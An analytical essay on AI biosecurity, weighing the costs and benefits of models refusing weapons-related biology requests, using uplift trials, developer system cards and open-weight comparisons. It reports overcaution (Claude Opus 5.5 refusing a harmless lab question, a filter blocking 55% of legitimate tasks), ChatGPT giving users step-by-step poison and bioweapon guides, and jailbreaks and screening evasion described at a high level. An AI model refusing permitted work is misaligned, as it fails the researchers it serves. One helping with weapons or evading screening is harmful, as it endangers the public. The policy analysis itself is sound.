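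Outsiders cannot check whether the developer removed every safeguard, asked hard enough questions, or gave the model enough time and computing power to perform at its best. They also cannot see the answers that experts graded.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons experts. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but objected that the finding relied heavily on the judgement of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three gave feedback on how far the model could help with chemical weapons.

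The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had understated the model's ability. In that test, people and models tried to work out and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text, which the reviewers priced at about $50. Based on specialist pay of $150 to $250 an hour, they estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources. Too small a budget lowers a score in the same way as a refusal, because the model fails at something it might have been able to do. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how the score changes with a larger budget.

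The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks. For other dangers, such as a model acting on its own, the company had given third parties a near-final version. The reviewers wrote that nobody outside the company had been asked to assess the weapons risks, but the public record shows only that Anthropic disclosed no such assessment. A private one may exist, though it would not help readers decide whether to believe the finding.

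Verified access would not solve this, since Anthropic keeps its safeguards against weapons work in place for approved life scientists. The reviewers suggest letting an outside body see all the private data behind the finding, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. SecureBio has already done this for a recent Anthropic risk report. Such a body could check the experts' grades and the model's budget without producing new dangerous answers, which would be much less risky for the public than giving many researchers an unfiltered model. Its conclusions would still depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

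### Testing the product that the public gets

Supporters of blocking can reply that most attackers will use the same product as the evaluator, with the same filters. On this view, the 45% in the first example is accurate and should matter to a government assessing current danger, because a member of the public would also have got help with only 45 of the 100 tasks.

The reply is right about one important question, which is how well the safeguards work. Only tests with the safeguards on can answer it, and outsiders can run them without special access. Cisco's researchers, for example, tested 15 models from five companies by steering conversations gradually towards biological weapons. They succeeded in 8% to 88% of attempts, depending on the model, according to The Next Web. A test without filters could not have found those differences. The GovAI experiment also tested a product as its users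 would have found it.

Evaluators have to decide how hard to try to get past a product's refusals, because a test that stops early can make the product look safer than it is. A score based on one polite attempt measures only the risk from users who give up after a refusal. According to The Next Web, Cisco's head of AI threat research said that every model's safeguards can fail against someone who keeps trying.

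The reply is weaker when a government wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. Suppose that in an uplift trial, 20% of volunteers with only the internet complete a test task, and 50% of those with an unfiltered model do. If safeguards stop 70% of the people who have the model, and those people do no better than the internet group, the success rate with the filtered model is 29%, compared with 50% without the safeguards.

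| What volunteers use | Share who succeed | Gain over the internet alone | Volunteers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | | |
| Model with safeguards | 29% | 9 points | About 350 |
| Model without safeguards | 50% | 30 points | About 36 |

The last column gives the number of people a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. Because the safeguards make the gain smaller, the outsider needs about ten times as many volunteers as the developer. With 50 people in each group, she would probably find no significant difference. She could truthfully report that the product gave no detectable help, and readers might wrongly conclude that the model could not help anyone.

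The 9-point figure applies to the public product as long as its filters work as they did during the trial. The 30-point figure matters if someone finds a reliable jailbreak, steals the model, or gets an account with looser limits. The company also needs the 30-point figure, because it cannot judge how strict its filters should be without knowing what they are holding back.

A policy analyst who advises a ministry needs measurements of what a model can do both with and without its filter. She can use tests of the public product to judge whether a chatbot makes a known threat easier to carry out this year. Outsiders can run many of these tests themselves if the provider lets them keep their accounts. She needs the unfiltered measurement to advise on laws that will apply for a decade, because a model of similar ability may later be available to download. For that, she has to rely on the developer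 or on someone the developer has given access.

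## How much misuse does blocking prevent?

A refusal takes away only the advantage that the blocked model has over the attacker's next best tool. If the attacker could do just as well with a search engine or another model, the refusal prevents no harm, however dangerous the request. The chance that a refusal prevents harm (c in the earlier rule for when to block) therefore depends on how much more the model helps than the alternatives do.

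### A laboratory trial of beginners

The best evidence about beginners comes from work in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that gene therapies use as a carrier.

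Of the 153 volunteers, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet. All of them received safety training but no protocol, and they had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and both groups rated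 YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that access to a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have lowered beginners' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. In the same analysis, they estimated a gain of only 1.3-fold for the whole sequence of three core tasks, whereas independent 1.4-fold gains on each task would compound to almost threefold.

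The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters cannot explain the small effect, although a model could still have refused a request on its own. The trial therefore roughly measures how much help such filters block. If the 1.4-fold estimate is right, a perfect filter that left beginners with only the internet would have prevented about 30% of their successes at a typical task. That figure would be about 62% at the top of the interval and zero at the bottom.

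The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out much of what an attacker would have to do, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

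### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic reached a more worrying conclusion about a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. In the model's June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated it as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident about this. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of success. Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller 2026 model, to be limited.

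The findings on Mythos 5 rest largely on planning exercises with a version of the model that had no safeguards. In one exercise, five teams developed plans for a catastrophic attack. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring and producing the agent, but every plan had critical gaps.

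Another exercise had a beneficial aim, protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic did not test any of the designs in a laboratory.

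Both sets of findings can be true. Hong and colleagues measured how well beginners could do hands-on lab work using models from mid-2025, while Anthropic measured how well trained scientists and skilled AI users could write plans using a model released a year later. A model could save a biologist months of reading and still leave a beginner unable to keep cells alive. The planning teams found the model least useful for production, which the trial showed to be hard. Anthropic's classification is also partly a precaution, because it applies the stricter safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

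Ordinary safeguards are better suited to stopping beginners than experts, although blocking experts should prevent the most harm if they gain the most from a model. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, the model tended to refuse to give practical details but still discussed concepts. SecureBio judged that this probably limits the help a beginner gets, but that an experienced person might still benefit from advice on where to direct research. Anthropic added the broad biology filter on Fable 5 partly to block such advice, since it wanted to restrict help with frontier research as well as with known weapons.

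No published laboratory trial appears to have tested the 2026 models with beginners or experts. Until one does, nobody can say how much of the advantage on written tasks carries over to laboratory work.

### Open-weight substitutes

Anthropic justified Fable 5's filters by saying that the model could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, but attackers may be able to get some of that help from open-weight models. The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests of ability. It found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap of 8 points on the index was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

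The lag depends on what the tests measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for computer attack and defence. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* points out that the four-month figure uses a generous definition of catching up. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If so, the general lag could be closer to eight months. None of these figures is specific to biology, so the lag on dangerous biology questions could be longer or shorter.

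For some harmless questions, open-weight models do not lag behind closed ones in any way that matters. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by the molecular biologist Joshua Quick and his colleague Bede Constantinides, gives an example. In September 2026, Quick asked several models why a soap-like substance removes human cells from patient samples most effectively in very salty water. Laboratories use this technique to find microbes in the samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models answered.

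| Model | Quick's grade | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75–85% | $0.61–0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60–85% | $0.04–0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70–75% | $0.30–0.36 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open-weight) | 70% | $0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | $2.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | $0.02 |

The ranges cover two settings for how much effort the model puts in. The test was a single question from ordinary biologists, graded by the person who wrote it. Refusing it kept nothing from anyone, since even Anthropic's previous model answered it well. The result is weak evidence about advanced weapons work, where the strongest closed models may have a much larger advantage.

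Persistent users have also got past the safeguards on leading closed models, so some attackers would not need a substitute for those models. Adding a publicly available filter to an open-weight model would not help much either, because an attacker who runs the model himself can leave the filter out. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the filter that caught the most threats also blocked 55% of legitimate tasks.

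### OpenAI's reluctance to refuse

Blocking more requests also prevents more legitimate use. OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make the models refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that executives told staff the models should not say "no" too often.

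Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow, and outside experts judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report the users to the authorities, as the law did not require it to. The company lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, according to The Decoder. Digital Trends reports that its later GPT-5.6 models are rated High for biological and chemical risk.

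The account is good evidence that people ask such questions and that some got answers a filter should have stopped, but much weaker evidence that more refusals would have prevented an attack. Neither outlet reports that any of these users made a weapon, and some may only have been curious or testing the model. A student may also understand a written guide but be unable to carry it out. In the laboratory trial, about 95% of the volunteers who had unfiltered models failed to complete the core tasks.

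### Laboratory skill and DNA orders

Sceptics argue that a lack of information seldom stops an attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a chain of steps: someone has to form a harmful intention and an idea, turn the idea into biological data, make a living agent from the data, grow and test it, and release it. A chatbot mainly helps with the early steps. The later ones require materials, equipment and practised skill, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access.

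In their review, no study that compared models with the internet reported a statistically significant gain. They therefore recommend studying the whole chain instead of testing only what models know. Their review predates the 2026 models, and some of its contributors worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI developers that stricter rules would burden. But others have since made the same point. Ynetnews reports that the virologist Gustavo Palacios compared viruses to complex machines, and it says that making a virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated hands-on work. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can compute and what a laboratory can carry out a significant constraint.

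AI developers use this argument too. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes press reports of alarming chatbot answers. Developers replied that the examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm, and that newer models would refuse some of the worst requests. If the first claim is right, refusing those requests from untrained people prevents little harm.

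The argument applies less well to people who already have laboratory skills. A microbiologist with a working laboratory can already do the practical work that stops beginners, and may lack only the specialist knowledge that a strong model supplies. Lack of laboratory skills could also become less of an obstacle for beginners. Hong and colleagues note that their results may not hold once people combine models with tools that automate laboratory work.

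If the later steps are the bottleneck, it makes sense to put controls there. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening applies whichever model the customer used, including an open-weight one, and it does not stop a policy analyst from asking about a past attack. Sceptics consider it a better control than a filter that blocks students and vaccine researchers.

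Screening has gaps, however, and AI may widen them. Ynetnews describes a study in *Science* in which AI tools generated thousands of variants of dangerous sequences, and some screening systems failed to detect them. The researchers also proposed ways to strengthen the systems. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design DNA orders that would get past screening. The model produced workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens on at least one screening method, below Anthropic's lower threshold for concern, which was 10.

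### Layers and delay

Supporters of blocking reply that a filter can be worth having even if other controls work better. Anthropic combines its filters with vetting of users who seek exemptions, payments for reported jailbreaks, monitoring for threats, rapid fixes and protection against theft of the model. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons low but not negligible. DNA screening, which Anthropic does not run, adds another layer of protection.

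An invented example shows how filtering a model and screening DNA orders interact. In it, 100 attacks would succeed with an unfiltered model if nobody screened DNA orders. If the model gives attackers the 1.4-fold advantage from the laboratory trial, about 70 would succeed with only the internet.

| Situation | Attacks that succeed without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Screening stops 80% of attacks | 20 | 14 |
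| The same, but blocked users switch to an open-weight model with a 1.3-fold advantage | 20 | 18 |
| The unfiltered model also helps attackers evade screening, which then stops only 60% | 40 | 14 |

The filter prevents six attacks in the first case, but only two if blocked users have a good substitute. It prevents 26 if the unfiltered model would also have weakened the screening. The case for combining a filter with other controls is therefore strongest where a closed model can help defeat those controls and open-weight models can't yet. Better screening leaves fewer attacks for the filter to prevent, unless the model can undermine the screening.

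Supporters also argue that delay is valuable even if open-weight models eventually catch up. If unrestricted answers from a new model added a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pandemic costing $1 trillion, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. A four-month delay would then be worth about $33 million, and a seven-month delay about $58 million. Each stronger generation of closed models brings a new delay. The delay is worth more if governments and companies use the time to improve screening, vaccines or disease detection.

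The anonymous biologist who criticised Anthropic in Cremieux drew the opposite conclusion from similar facts, saying that rules on closed models would do nothing in practice except delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year. The disagreement is partly about the size of the risk. Eight months is a long time if a model makes a pandemic appreciably more likely, but too little to justify blocking thousands of biologists if the model only saves experts some reading. The delay would also end early if someone found a reliable way past the safeguards.

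Blocking can make misuse harder to detect if it drives users away. OpenAI could suspend the people who asked ChatGPT about weapons because it could see their conversations. If a refusal sends someone to an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see what they ask next. The provider of a closed model may therefore prevent more harm by refusing only the most dangerous details and continuing to monitor the account than by blocking so broadly that users leave.

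### When misuse researchers switch to open-weight models

Misuse researchers can use the same substitutes as attackers. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has no account to lose and no provider storing her documents for 30 days. She can also keep an exact copy of the model, so nobody can change a filter halfway through her study. She doesn't need specialized equipment, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. The largest open-weight models need more powerful hardware or an outside host, which may have its own terms and filters.

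Researchers who switch to open-weight models can still do much of their desk work. A policy analyst can ask one about a past attack, and the organisers of an uplift trial can use one to grade volunteers' plans, as long as they check its grades against those of human experts. Researchers can also run some tests of dangerous capabilities. An evaluator with 300 virology questions can measure how well an open-weight model answers them, and her result matters to a government because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But if she reports a flaw, the developer can't fix it in the copies people already have.

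Researchers can also compare refusals across many models, as SecureBio did when it ran BioTIER on open and closed models from ten developers. But results for an open-weight model don't show how a particular closed product behaves. The doctoral student who wants to know how often Fable's filter misses disguised requests can develop her method on another model, but she has to measure the failure rate on Fable itself.

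The largest loss is knowledge of what the strongest closed models add beyond open-weight ones. Closed frontier models can probably do at least as much as an open-weight model does in a study, but there is no reliable way to calculate how much more. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index is a gap in general ability, and the laboratory trial showed that high test scores can be a poor predictor of what people achieve there. A new ability might also appear first in a closed model, and studies of open-weight models would then miss it for months.

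SecureBio's work for OpenAI shows what researchers can learn with deeper access. For a week in April 2026, it tested GPT-5.5 before release with the biology filters off, and found that the model outscored nearly all of the human specialists on four tests of biological knowledge. The model itself still refused so many tasks in a protein design test that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. For its later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio also received a version without refusals. A researcher limited to open-weight models could not have produced either set of results. NTI says that limiting access to models may prevent some misuse but may also make it harder for those who write the rules to see what the models can do.

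The benefit of a refusal depends on how much more the closed model would help a misuser than its substitutes would. Measuring this directly would require a trial with three groups: one with only the internet, one with the best open-weight model, and one with an unfiltered closed model. An outside researcher can run the first two but needs the developer's help for the third. The trial would also need many volunteers. If 40% succeeded with the open-weight model and 50% with the closed one, each group would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with the roughly 76 per group that Hong and colleagues had.
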